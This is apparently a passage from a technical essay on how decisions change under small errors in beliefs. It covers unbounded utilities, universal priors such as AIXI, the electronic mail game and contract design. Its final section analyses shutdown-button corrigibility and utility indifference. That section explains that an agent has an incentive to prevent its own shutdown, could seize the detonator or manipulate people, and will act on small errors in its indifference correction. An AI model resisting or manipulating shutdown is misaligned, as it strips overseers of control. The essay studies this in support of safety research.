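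Conditioning does become computable if the data are discrete, or if the agent observes them with independent noise whose density a program can compute and bound. In the coin example, adding Gaussian noise to the number makes the probability of heads a smooth function of the reading, but the agent can no longer be certain how the coin landed.

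## Unbounded stakes, tiny probabilities and universal priors

The reversals in the last section needed evidence that had been very improbable beforehand. If nothing limits how good or bad an outcome can be, an agent's choice can reverse before any evidence arrives, and from any starting belief, however far that belief is from a tie between options.

### Reversing any ranking

Suppose that under belief P, option A has a higher expected utility than option B by an amount d. Pick any ε above zero, and a state s in which B is better than A by more than d(1 − ε)/ε. Then B has the higher expected utility under the belief

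(1 − ε)P + ε × (certainty of s),

which is within ε of P in total variation distance.

In the proceed-or-wait example, an agent that is 99.5% confident of safety proceeds, with a lead of 0.5 in expected payoff. It waits if it also assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to a state where proceeding loses more than 500 million. If losses are unlimited, the spread of payoff differences is infinite, so an arbitrarily small change in belief can flip the choice, however large the lead. A preference for waiting is equally fragile if the possible gains from proceeding are also unlimited.

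The best attainable value also jumps from 0.5 to 0 for every ε, provided the loss is large enough. The maximum theorem does not apply because an option's expected utility is no longer a continuous function of the belief. An outlier made squared error unstable for the same reason.

### The St Petersburg gamble

In the construction above, every expected utility is still finite. In the St Petersburg gamble it is not. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected utility is

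½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite sum. If the game pays nothing unless heads comes up within n tosses, it is worth n. The 30-toss and 1,000-toss versions are less than one in a billion apart in total variation, but one is worth 30 and the other 1,000.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that no outcome has exactly the same value as the full gamble, so calling the gamble infinitely valuable does not work either. The gamble is better than any finite payoff, because it is better than every shortened version of itself. But it is sure to pay a finite amount, so it is worse than any outcome that is better than every finite payoff.

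This can lead an agent to a sure loss. Suppose an agent values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. Someone across town offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket for a second, independent gamble. The trip costs $50, which seems worth paying. On arrival, the agent learns that the second ticket has won $16. The agent values an unplayed ticket above any finite sum, so it keeps its own and goes home $50 poorer. It could have foreseen this, because the same would have happened whatever the second ticket had won.

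### Which axioms clash

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*, which applies to any finite or countably infinite list of mutually exclusive events that covers every possibility. If an agent likes B at least as much as A given each event, it should like B at least as much overall, and it should strictly prefer B overall if it does so given at least one event. For finite lists, this is a standard axiom of expected utility theory. With two St Petersburg tickets, the agent prefers the second given any result of the first, and the first given any result of the second, so the principle would require it to prefer each ticket to the other. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for the finite axiom, such as that an agent shouldn't pay to avoid information, support the infinite version equally well.

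Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function, or even transitive preferences. Three axioms clash:

- *Antisymmetry*: the agent never prefers both A to B and B to A.
- *Unbounded Utilities*: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, so the agent would always swap one for a 50% chance of the next.
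- *Dominance*: if every gamble in one list is better than its counterpart in another, a lottery over the first list is better than the same lottery over the second.

The clash appears in a lottery with payoffs 0, 1, 3, 9, 27, … and probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, 1/32, …. Replacing any of these payoffs with a coin toss between the next payoff and nothing is an improvement, so by Dominance the lottery with every payoff replaced is better than the original. But the chance of getting 1 is now half of ½, the chance of getting 3 is half of ¼, and so on, so the new lottery is identical to the original and the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

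If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, a weaker form of Dominance is enough. It requires only that if every gamble in a lottery is better than a given outcome, the lottery is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. For example, a lottery might have payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …. If we pair the payoffs from the start, every pair has a negative expected payoff, so the lottery is worse than getting nothing. If we set the first payoff aside and pair the rest, every group has a positive expected payoff, so the same lottery is better than getting nothing.

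Several commenters on Christiano's post would keep unbounded utility but allow only beliefs under which extreme outcomes are improbable enough for expected utility to converge. This avoids the contradictions but does not restore continuity. The reversal at the start of this section adds only one outcome to the agent's belief, so expected utility still converges after the change, and the ranking still reverses.

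Satisfying the Countable Sure Thing Principle does not guarantee continuity either. In an example from Russell and Isaacs, someone can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home, and regards the aquarium as infinitely better than the park. She compares options by their chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle. She prefers a sure trip to the park to staying at home, but if staying at home brought even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium, she would choose to stay at home.

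### Expected utility under algorithmic priors

Could an agent's prior make enormous payoffs improbable enough by itself? For one natural class of priors the answer is no. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits its data so far.
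- Each of these has a positive probability, and a program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the number of the hypothesis in a standard list of programs.
- The utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded function that a program can compute.

The expected utility of any input that the agent has not yet tried then fails to converge. The proof runs as follows:

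1. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the input. No program can compute a function that keeps up with B, so B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. From each record-setting program, construct a hypothesis that fits the data and yields a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value.
3. By the second condition, 1 divided by the probability of this hypothesis is at most some computable function of n.
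4. Infinitely often, therefore, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

Informally, a short program can specify a huge number. If it takes 50 extra bits to specify a payoff 10¹⁰⁰ times larger, a prior that halves with each bit falls by a factor of only about 10¹⁵.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that interact with an environment over time and whose utility depends only on what they perceive. More evidence does not help, because the environments in the proof agree with everything the agent has observed. If utility is unbounded in both directions in a computable sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent can escape with a smaller set of hypotheses or an uncomputable utility function, but de Blanc suggests that a bounded utility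 function may be simplest.

The problem may also arise without such exotic priors. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our actual evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future with no defined expected value. If so, someone who simply adds up value and maximises its expectation could never rank one real option above another.

### Ignoring small probabilities

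Monton (2019), *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that agents treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This blocks the reversal whenever ε is below the cutoff, but it creates another discontinuity at the cutoff. If an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and a million lives are at stake, the expected deaths it counts drop from about 100 to zero when the probability falls just below the cutoff.

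The rule also depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. A 0.5% risk to the same million people counts as 5,000 expected deaths. If an engineer lists it as 100 separate failure modes of 0.005% each, every one is below the cutoff and the agent ignores the whole risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that an agent that ignores improbable states cannot avoid this dependence. Such an agent is also indifferent between two risks below the cutoff, even if one is much smaller.

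Repeated decisions cause a similar problem. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of roughly 8 in a million. An agent with the cutoff above would ignore this risk each time and never look. If it crossed once a day for 80 years, its chance of a serious injury would be about 20%.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, formulate a more defensible version, *tail discounting*. It orders a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and disregards a probability of ε at each end, except to break ties. The 100 failure modes all lie in the same tail, so splitting the risk within one decision no longer matters. Tail discounting also removes the jump, since a disaster with probability p above the cutoff now gets a weight of about p − ε instead of p:

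| Risk to a million people | Expected deaths | Counted under a simple cutoff | Counted under tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0099% | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0101% | 101 | 101 | about 1 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 200 | about 100 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,000 | about 4,900 |

The tail-discounted value of an option changes continuously with the belief in total variation, even if utility is unbounded, because a small enough contamination always stays in the tails. But the change can be arbitrarily steep. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives counts for less than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is slightly below the cutoff and the second slightly above it. Raising the first probability to 10⁻⁷⁰ above the cutoff makes the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives worth about 10¹⁰ lives.

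Long shots above the cutoff remain a problem too. With a cutoff of 0.00001, any sure payoff is still worse than a 0.000011 chance of something large enough. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts of this kind or to cyclic preferences.

A different defence, from Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down*, is that our evidence is usually too coarse to fix the probabilities of very improbable outcomes, which sometimes justifies rounding them down to zero. The premise is sound, since nobody can tell whether a novel disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁸. But the evidence is also too coarse to distinguish 10⁻¹⁵ from zero, and with unlimited stakes that difference can decide the choice.

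### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas show that these difficulties belong to a more general dilemma. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

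Every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three properties:

- *Recklessness*: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better.
- *Timidity*: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a reduction in its probability, however slight we require the reduction to be.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

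If a ranking is not timid, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight reduction in probability. Repeating this trade finitely many times can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive level, with a larger payoff at each step. If the ranking is also transitive, it places the final gamble above the original sure payoff, so it is reckless.

Reckless preferences are always discontinuous. Given a sure payoff x, a reckless agent would, for each n, rather have a 1/n chance of some payoff yₙ than x. As n grows, these gambles converge in total variation to getting nothing for certain, which is worse than x, so the preference reverses at the limit. This argument does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

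Timidity does not require a jump. Suppose utility cannot exceed 1 and a sure payoff has a utility of 0.9995. A 0.999 chance of the best possible payoff has an expected utility of at most 0.999, so the agent refuses to swap the sure payoff for it, even though expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities. The simple cutoff is also timid, but it does jump. An agent can avoid both recklessness and timidity by giving up transitivity. But if it prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before and the first to the last, it has no best choice, because it prefers some other ticket to any it might pick.

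### The case for bounded utility and its price

Bounding utility preserves more than the other escapes do. Expected utility is then defined for every belief, including the algorithmic priors in de Blanc's theorems. The Countable Sure Thing Principle holds, so an agent can't be led to trade St Petersburg tickets at a loss. The earlier continuity bounds apply again, and a choice whose expected utility is clearly highest remains the best under any small enough error.

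As before, a wider range of payoffs means that a smaller error can reverse the choice. If the proceed-or-wait agent has a lead of 0.5 and losses can reach a trillion, a shift in probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³ can be enough to reverse it. A tight bound on payoffs makes the choice robust in practice, but it treats very different outcomes as nearly equal.

Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent for whom 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already close to the upper bound on value. Such an agent might refuse to raise the prize for heads in a coin toss from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ years if tails would then bring one extra second of misery. Its choices can also depend on how lives have gone in distant galaxies. If enough of them have gone well, total value is already near the bound, and helping hundreds of millions of people here adds almost no value.

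A lower bound on utility is more alarming because it encourages gambling when things are bad. Suppose the worst possible utility is −1, a million deaths has a utility of −0.9995, and a billion deaths has a utility of almost exactly −1. Rather than accept a million deaths for certain, the agent would take a 99.9% chance of a billion deaths and a 0.1% chance of none. The designer of an artificial agent can reduce this effect by placing the bound far beyond any realistic disaster, but the agent then becomes sensitive to tiny probabilities again. People may not be able to choose a bound at all. Christiano remarks that unbounded utility describes what someone prefers, and that it is unclear whether a person can simply reject it.

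### Universal agents and the choice of language

An agent with bounded rewards still depends on its prior. AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward, with each reward between 0 and 1. In one standard version, an environment's prior weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program in a chosen programming language.

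For prediction, the choice of language matters little. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator, and changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that nothing similar holds for action. For almost any fixed policy, some choice of language makes AIXI follow it. Their construction has five steps:

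1. Take any computable policy π, the original prior mixture ξ of all environments, and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first deviation on, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture, ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every computable environment positive weight, and it corresponds to a programming language in which ν has a very short program.
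4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence changes their relative weights of 1 to ε.
5. Following π is worth what it was worth under ξ. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because ν, with nearly all the weight, pays nothing. If π is worth more than ε, following it is the only optimal action.

With ε at 0.01, the agent keeps to π as long as it expects π to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call a prior that causes this behavior a *dogmatic prior*. AIXI can get stuck with a policy that guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly, earning a third of the available reward, although random guessing would earn half. On a slot machine with several arms, the agent can stay forever on any arm that sometimes pays out.

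This change of prior is large in total variation, because a single environment's weight rises from a tiny value to about 99%. It looks small only in that a 7-bit translator is enough to run the old language inside the new one, and that an agent following π sees exactly what it would have expected under the old prior. If we instead gave ν a weight of 0.1% and left the rest of the prior in proportion, the agent would initially give up a better plan for π only if the plan's advantage was below 0.1% of its value. The theorem therefore rules out a performance guarantee that holds for every prior with positive weight on the truth, but it does not show that AIXI's behaviour is discontinuous in its prior.

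Another construction in the same paper can produce a real jump. For an agent that cares about only its first m steps, Leike and Hutter define an *indifference prior*. With two possible actions, every program in the prior's programming language starts with m bits that specify at which steps to swap them. All the swap patterns have equal weight, so every policy has the same expected value. Adding the punishing environment for any policy π, built from this prior, with a weight of one in a trillion makes deviating from π slightly worse than following it, so π becomes the only optimal policy. An arbitrarily small change in the prior can thus select any policy, although the expected value at stake is equally small. The language is highly artificial, since its shortest program is longer than m bits.

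In an ordinary language, the program for a punishing environment has to include a description of π, which lowers the environment's weight. Designers might therefore require a natural language, but Leike and Hutter note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". If designers instead require short translators to and from a reference language, they still have to decide which reference language to use.

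The underlying problem is that the agent never tests whether deviating is as bad as it believes. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic prior reduces the weight of the true environment by a factor of about 100. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor at random moments, so in their regret bound this reduction would add only 4.6 to the term ln(1/w). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that adding exploration to AIXI, such as Thompson sampling, alleviates the problem. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall in value goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the language. But this shortfall is relative to the best the agent could still do from its current position, so BayesExp can meet the standard by falling into a trap where no action earns much. It also has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely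 to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

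## Games in which almost common knowledge is not enough

In a game, unlike in most of the problems so far, the agent's best action depends on what the other players will do as well as on the facts. It therefore depends on what they believe, including what they believe about the agent. A player's *first-order belief* is about the facts. A *second-order belief* is about the facts and the other players' first-order beliefs, and higher orders follow the same pattern. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If this series stops at any level, however high, the players may have to act very differently than they would under common knowledge.

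### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein demonstrated this in 1989 with the electronic mail game. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, use a version in which two players, here called Ann and Bob, each decide whether to invest in a joint project. Staying out always pays 0. Investing pays the following:

| State | Other player invests | Other player stays out |
|---|---|---|
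| Good | 1 | −2 |
| Bad | −2 | −2 |

In the good state, investing is worthwhile only if the other player invests with probability at least ⅔. If it is common knowledge that the state is good, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for both to stay out, since in either case neither player gains by changing their action alone.

Now suppose the state is bad with probability ε, and only Ann learns which state it is. If it is good, her computer sends Bob's a message. Bob's computer automatically confirms, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message goes missing with probability ε, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then decides. With ε = 1%, the reasoning goes as follows:

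1. If the state is bad, Ann knows this and stays out.
2. Suppose Bob's computer has sent nothing. Either the state is bad, which had probability ε, or it is good and Ann's first message went missing, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it is bad is therefore 1/(2 − ε), or about 50.25%. Even if Ann would invest in the good state, Bob's expected payoff from investing is only 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 ≈ −0.51, so he stays out.
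3. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went missing or Bob's confirmation did. By the same calculation, the chance that it was her message is 50.25%. In that case Bob's computer has sent nothing and he stays out, by step 2. Ann can expect at most −0.51 from investing, so she stays out.
4. Suppose Bob's computer has sent one message and received no reply. There is a 50.25% chance that this message went missing, in which case Ann is in the position of step 3 and stays out. So Bob stays out.

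The same argument applies after every further confirmation. If Ann's computer has sent 50 messages and received 49 replies, she knows that the state is good, that Bob knows it, that he knows she knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. But her last message is still slightly more likely than not to have been lost. If it was, Bob's computer has sent only 49 messages, and by the earlier steps of the argument he stays out.

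Reducing ε makes the exchange longer, but 1/(2 − ε) never falls below one half, so the players do not invest at any ε above zero. At ε = 0 the good state is common knowledge, and they can both invest and get 1 each. Their best equilibrium payoff therefore jumps from 0 to 1. With even a tiny ε, they lose the whole value of the project, whereas a single agent near a tie loses almost nothing when its choice flips.

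The result holds even when the bad state has a probability of 51%, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. *Faulty Communication* finds that it also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. But the result depends on the payoffs. If a lone investor in the good state lost only 0.5, investing would require only a ⅓ chance that the other player invests. Ann's 49.75% confidence that her first message arrived would then be enough, and anyone whose computer had sent a message could invest.

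The confirmations prevent coordination. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message and Bob's computer never replies. In the good state, Ann is 99% sure that the message arrived. If Bob invests whenever he receives it, she expects 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 from investing. Both players then invest about 98% of the time. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) gets a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, as long as messages fail rarely enough.

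### Common belief at probability p

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, identified *common p-belief* as what the confirmations destroy. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, every player gives it probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened, and everyone gives the fact probability at least p whenever that event happens. Everyone then believes the fact with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on at every level.

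In the one-message game, the event "the state is good and the message arrived" is 0.99-evident, because when it happens Bob is certain of it and Ann is 99% sure. With confirmations, no event made up of good-state cases is p-evident for any p of ½ or more. Any such event includes a case with the fewest messages. In that case, one player assigns a probability above ½ to the case with one message fewer, which is outside the event.

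Monderer and Samet's theorem covers *strict* equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does worse. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief, for p close enough to 1, the game has an equilibrium in which the players almost always act as they would under common knowledge. Oyama (2015) sets out the proof in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, and it is short when applied to the investment game. If both players invest whenever the good state is common ⅔-belief, then in those cases each assigns a probability of at least ⅔ to the other investing, so investing is a best response. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will choose this equilibrium, since both staying out is also an equilibrium.

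The exact definition of almost common knowledge matters. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) compares common p-belief with *iterated p-belief*, which checks one chain of beliefs at a time: Ann believes the fact, Ann believes that Bob believes it, Ann believes that Bob believes that she believes it, and likewise starting from Bob. One of Morris's examples can be described as the roll of a die, where the fact is that the roll is at most 3. Ann learns which of the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the roll. Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}.

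After a roll of 3, every link of both chains holds with probability at least 0.6, but the fact is not common 0.6-belief. Bob assigns probability ⅔ to "Ann believes the fact" and ⅔ to "Ann believes that I believe it", but only ⅓ to both being true. Morris proves that, for any p below 1, a fact can almost always be iterated p-belief and yet never be common belief at, say, 0.51. So confirming each link separately, even with very high confidence, is not enough for coordination.

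### Making any reasonable action the only one

An action is *rationalisable* if it survives the repeated removal of every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions. Under common knowledge of the good state, both investing and staying out are rationalisable. With the confirmations, only staying out is rationalisable, but a different account of what the players know can make investing the only rationalisable action.

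In a variant of the game, a great state replaces the bad one, and investing in it pays 2 whatever the other player does. The great state has a probability of ½, and 60% of messages go missing. If Bob receives nothing, he puts the probability of the great state at 62.5%. Investing is then worth at least 0.5 to him, so he invests. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, she puts the probability that it went missing at 71%. That is above ⅔, so she invests too, and the argument extends to higher numbers of messages as before. This adapts an example from Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*.

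After k messages, the players in both stories have the same first k levels of belief as players who have common knowledge of the good state. But they can only stay out in one story and can only invest in the other, so knowing their first thousand levels of belief would not be enough to predict what they would do.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is general. If an action is rationalisable for a player in a model with finitely many states and types, an arbitrarily small change to the player's beliefs at each level can make it the only rationalisable action. It remains the only one under further small changes. The theorem assumes *richness*, which means that for every action, some possible state makes that action best whatever the other players do.

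The proof generalises the e-mail game. If an action is rationalisable for Ann, it is a best response to some belief about the state and Bob's action. The proof replaces each part of this belief in which Bob plays b with one in which Bob is certain of a state where b is best whatever Ann does. Ann's beliefs about the state stay the same, but she now has only one possible view of what Bob will do. After a tiny adjustment to break any tie, her action is the only best response. Repeating the construction moves the change to higher and higher levels of belief.

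A player with several rationalisable actions is therefore much like a single agent at a tie, because a small change in beliefs can leave only one action rationalisable, and different changes can leave different actions. Economists often choose among several equilibria with an extra criterion, such as picking the one that is best for everyone. Under richness, a prediction made this way is robust only if it already holds for every rationalisable action.

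Penta (2013) objects that richness drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs at once, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. In the investment game, suppose it is common knowledge that the great state is impossible. Staying out is then an equilibrium in both remaining states, so no change in higher-order beliefs can make investing the only rationalisable action. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, works out which narrower predictions survive when an analyst drops only some of these assumptions. One surviving prediction assumes that players who see a surprising move look for a rational explanation before concluding that the other player is irrational.

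### Which beliefs are close?

In the theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz, two players' beliefs are close if they nearly agree, in the sense of weak convergence, on the first k levels for some large k, even if they differ completely at higher levels. Dekel and colleagues argue that this measure ignores the levels that determine behaviour in the e-mail game. In their *strategic topology*, beliefs are close only if they lead to similar behaviour in every game.

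One way to compare behaviour is to find the smallest loss of payoff that players would have to tolerate for an action to be rationalisable. For investing, this loss is 0 under common knowledge, but after any finite number of messages it is (1 + ε)/(2 − ε), which is always above ½. By this measure, the beliefs in the e-mail game never get close to common knowledge. Where several actions are strictly rationalisable, they remain rationalisable under all nearby beliefs, so having more than one rationalisable action is no longer a borderline case.

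This restores continuity partly by definition, because it measures closeness of beliefs by closeness of behaviour. In *Uniform topologies on types*, Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010) give a condition on the beliefs themselves, which is that they converge at every level, at a rate that is uniform across levels. This condition generalises common p-belief and is enough for behaviour to converge in every game. It is also necessary if the limiting beliefs come from a finite model.

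Weinstein and Yildiz defend their measure by arguing that an analyst can observe only finitely many levels of belief. This limit is a good reason to distrust an analyst's predictions if the evidence comes from asking players about each level in turn. But a single p-evident event establishes p-belief at every level at once. If people hear an announcement in the same room, and whenever everyone hears it each person is 99% sure that everyone did, nobody has to check the higher levels.

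### Contracts that depend on common knowledge

Economists have designed institutions that rely on common knowledge. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, examine a type of contract that John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed in 1988. A buyer values a good at 14 if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both parties know the quality but a court cannot verify it, and they want the price to equal the true value. The contract works as follows:

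1. The buyer announces the quality. If the announcement is "high", the buyer pays 14.
2. If it is "low", the seller can accept a price of 10 or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts this offer, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

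Suppose the quality is high and the buyer lies. After a challenge, buying for 6 is worth 8 to the buyer and the coin toss only 7, so the buyer accepts. The seller then gets 15 instead of 10, and so has a reason to challenge. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, but would have had 0 by telling the truth. If the quality is low, the buyer would refuse the offer, since 10 − 6 = 4 is less than the 5 from the coin toss, and the seller would lose money by challenging. The buyer therefore always tells the truth.

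Now suppose each party has a slightly unreliable signal of the quality, and the buyer's signal is much more accurate. If buyers tell the truth, a seller who has seen a high signal and hears "low" concludes that the buyer saw a low signal and is probably right. When ε = 1% and the two qualities are equally likely, the odds that the buyer is right are 200 to 1 in one of the paper's noise models. The seller doesn't challenge, so a buyer with a high signal can lie and gain about 4. Aghion and colleagues prove that as the noise goes to zero, no sequence of equilibria approaches truth-telling. With a different pattern of noise, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges.

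Their general theorem shows that arbitrarily small doubts about the state can create an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. It covers any multi-stage contract with finitely many states and strategies, if the rule that the contract enforces fails a condition called *Maskin monotonicity*. Under this condition, a rule that selects an outcome in one state must also select it in any other state where the outcome falls in nobody's ranking. The rule that the buyer pays the true value fails this condition, because a sale at 10 is no less attractive to either party when the quality is high, but the price under the rule is then 14.

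Under these small doubts, the true state is still common p-belief with p close to 1, but this does not guarantee truth-telling. Monderer and Samet's theorem covers only strict equilibria, and truth-telling in this contract is not strict, because sellers lose nothing by planning to leave lies unchallenged if buyers never lie. When a buyer does lie, the seller has to interpret an announcement that had almost no chance of occurring, and a tiny doubt about the signals can then dominate that interpretation. The posteriors in earlier sections were sensitive to small changes for the same reason.

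### The contract in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), tested a similar contract on 348 students in Melbourne. In each period a buyer and a seller traded a container worth 70 or 20 units. Each privately saw a ball drawn from it, usually red for 70 and blue for 20. Everyone played ten periods in which the colour always matched the value and ten in which a ball had the wrong colour 5% or 10% of the time. Half of the 16 sessions started with the error-free periods.

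The price was half the announced value. A challenge cost the buyer a fine of 25 and led to an offer at 25 after an announcement of "20", or at 75 after "70". For a container worth 70, a buyer who responded sensibly to a challenge would therefore earn:

| Announcement | Seller accepts | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| "70" (true) | 35 | −25 |
| "20" (false) | 60 | 20 |

Even with reliable colours, buyers lied about high-value containers more than 30% of the time. Sellers challenged over 90% of lies and less than 5% of truthful announcements, so a lie earned about 24 and the truth about 32. But many buyers feared that sellers would challenge the truth. A buyer who thinks the chance of this is more than a quarter expects to earn more by lying, even if sellers challenge every lie. When the researchers paid buyers to state their beliefs accurately, most of the buyers who had announced values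 truthfully also thought that lying would earn more. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from a preference for honesty and not from the contract.

Unreliable colours raised the share of lies by another 15 to 25 percentage points, and experience did not reduce it. Buyers also became more likely to expect lies to go unchallenged. In follow-up sessions, an error rate of only 1% produced as many lies as 5%. This is better evidence of a jump than the two-point comparisons in the language-model experiments, because the effect did not shrink with the error rate. However, some buyers may have reacted simply to hearing that signals could be wrong.

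The researchers also tried a simpler contract in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of "70". When colours were reliable, this greatly reduced lying, which confirms that fear of unjustified challenges had caused most of the lying under the original contract. When colours were unreliable, lies remained common, so noise had a separate effect.

The experiment is an imperfect test of the theory, though. If players care only about money, then in the equilibrium that the researchers consider most plausible under noise, buyers tell the truth and sellers sometimes challenge them without cause. The researchers' prediction that noise would increase lying also assumes that buyers will give up some money to punish a seller who challenges them.

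## Guarantees for AI agents that rest on a tie, a cutoff or an exact prior

The contract in the last section broke down partly because sellers lost nothing by leaving lies unchallenged. One well-known design for AI agents creates this kind of indifference on purpose. Other designs need the agent's uncertainty to exceed the human's error rate, or the agent's belief in the true hypothesis to stay above a cutoff. Each design comes with a theorem, and in practice it matters what happens when the theorem's condition almost holds.

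### Utility indifference

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can usually achieve more while running. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. This offers little protection because a capable AI could take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong therefore considers making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

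Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study this idea in a model where the agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function, N, for normal operation and another, S, that rewards shutting down. If the reward for shutting down is a fixed number, a low number gives the agent a reason to prevent a press, and a high number gives it a reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to S after a press:

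correction = (expected N if nobody presses the button) − (expected S if somebody does).

Both expectations take the agent's first action as given. The agent now expects the same utility with and without a press, so the probability of a press no longer affects its calculation. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press, and that it will not give up any utility, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

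Suppose the correction is too low by η. The agent's expected utility is then lower by η times the probability of a press, so reducing that probability by δ is worth δη. With η = 1, an agent that can reduce the probability from 50% to zero will do so if it has to give up less than 0.5 units of utility. If the correction is too high by 1, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 units to raise the probability from 50% to 100%. An error of any size gives the agent a strict preference, but the preference affects its behaviour only if influencing the button requires giving up less than δη.

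*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) covers the case where an agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed without giving anything up. The agent will then reliably prevent the press if it even slightly prefers what it expects without one, and reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference. Soares and colleagues note that the reward for shutting down has to be more exact when the agent gives up less by manipulating people. A more capable agent would probably find ways to manipulate people while giving up less, so its reward would need to be more exact.

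Under the theorem, the agent is exactly indifferent even if its beliefs are wrong, as long as it uses the same beliefs for its plans and for the correction. It may no longer be exactly indifferent if the two calculations use different beliefs, for example because the programmers fixed the correction in advance or the agent approximates it. If N ranges from 0 to 100 and the two distributions are 0.001 apart in total variation, the correction can be wrong by 0.1. If the agent unexpectedly wins a lottery, a correction fixed beforehand would be far too low.

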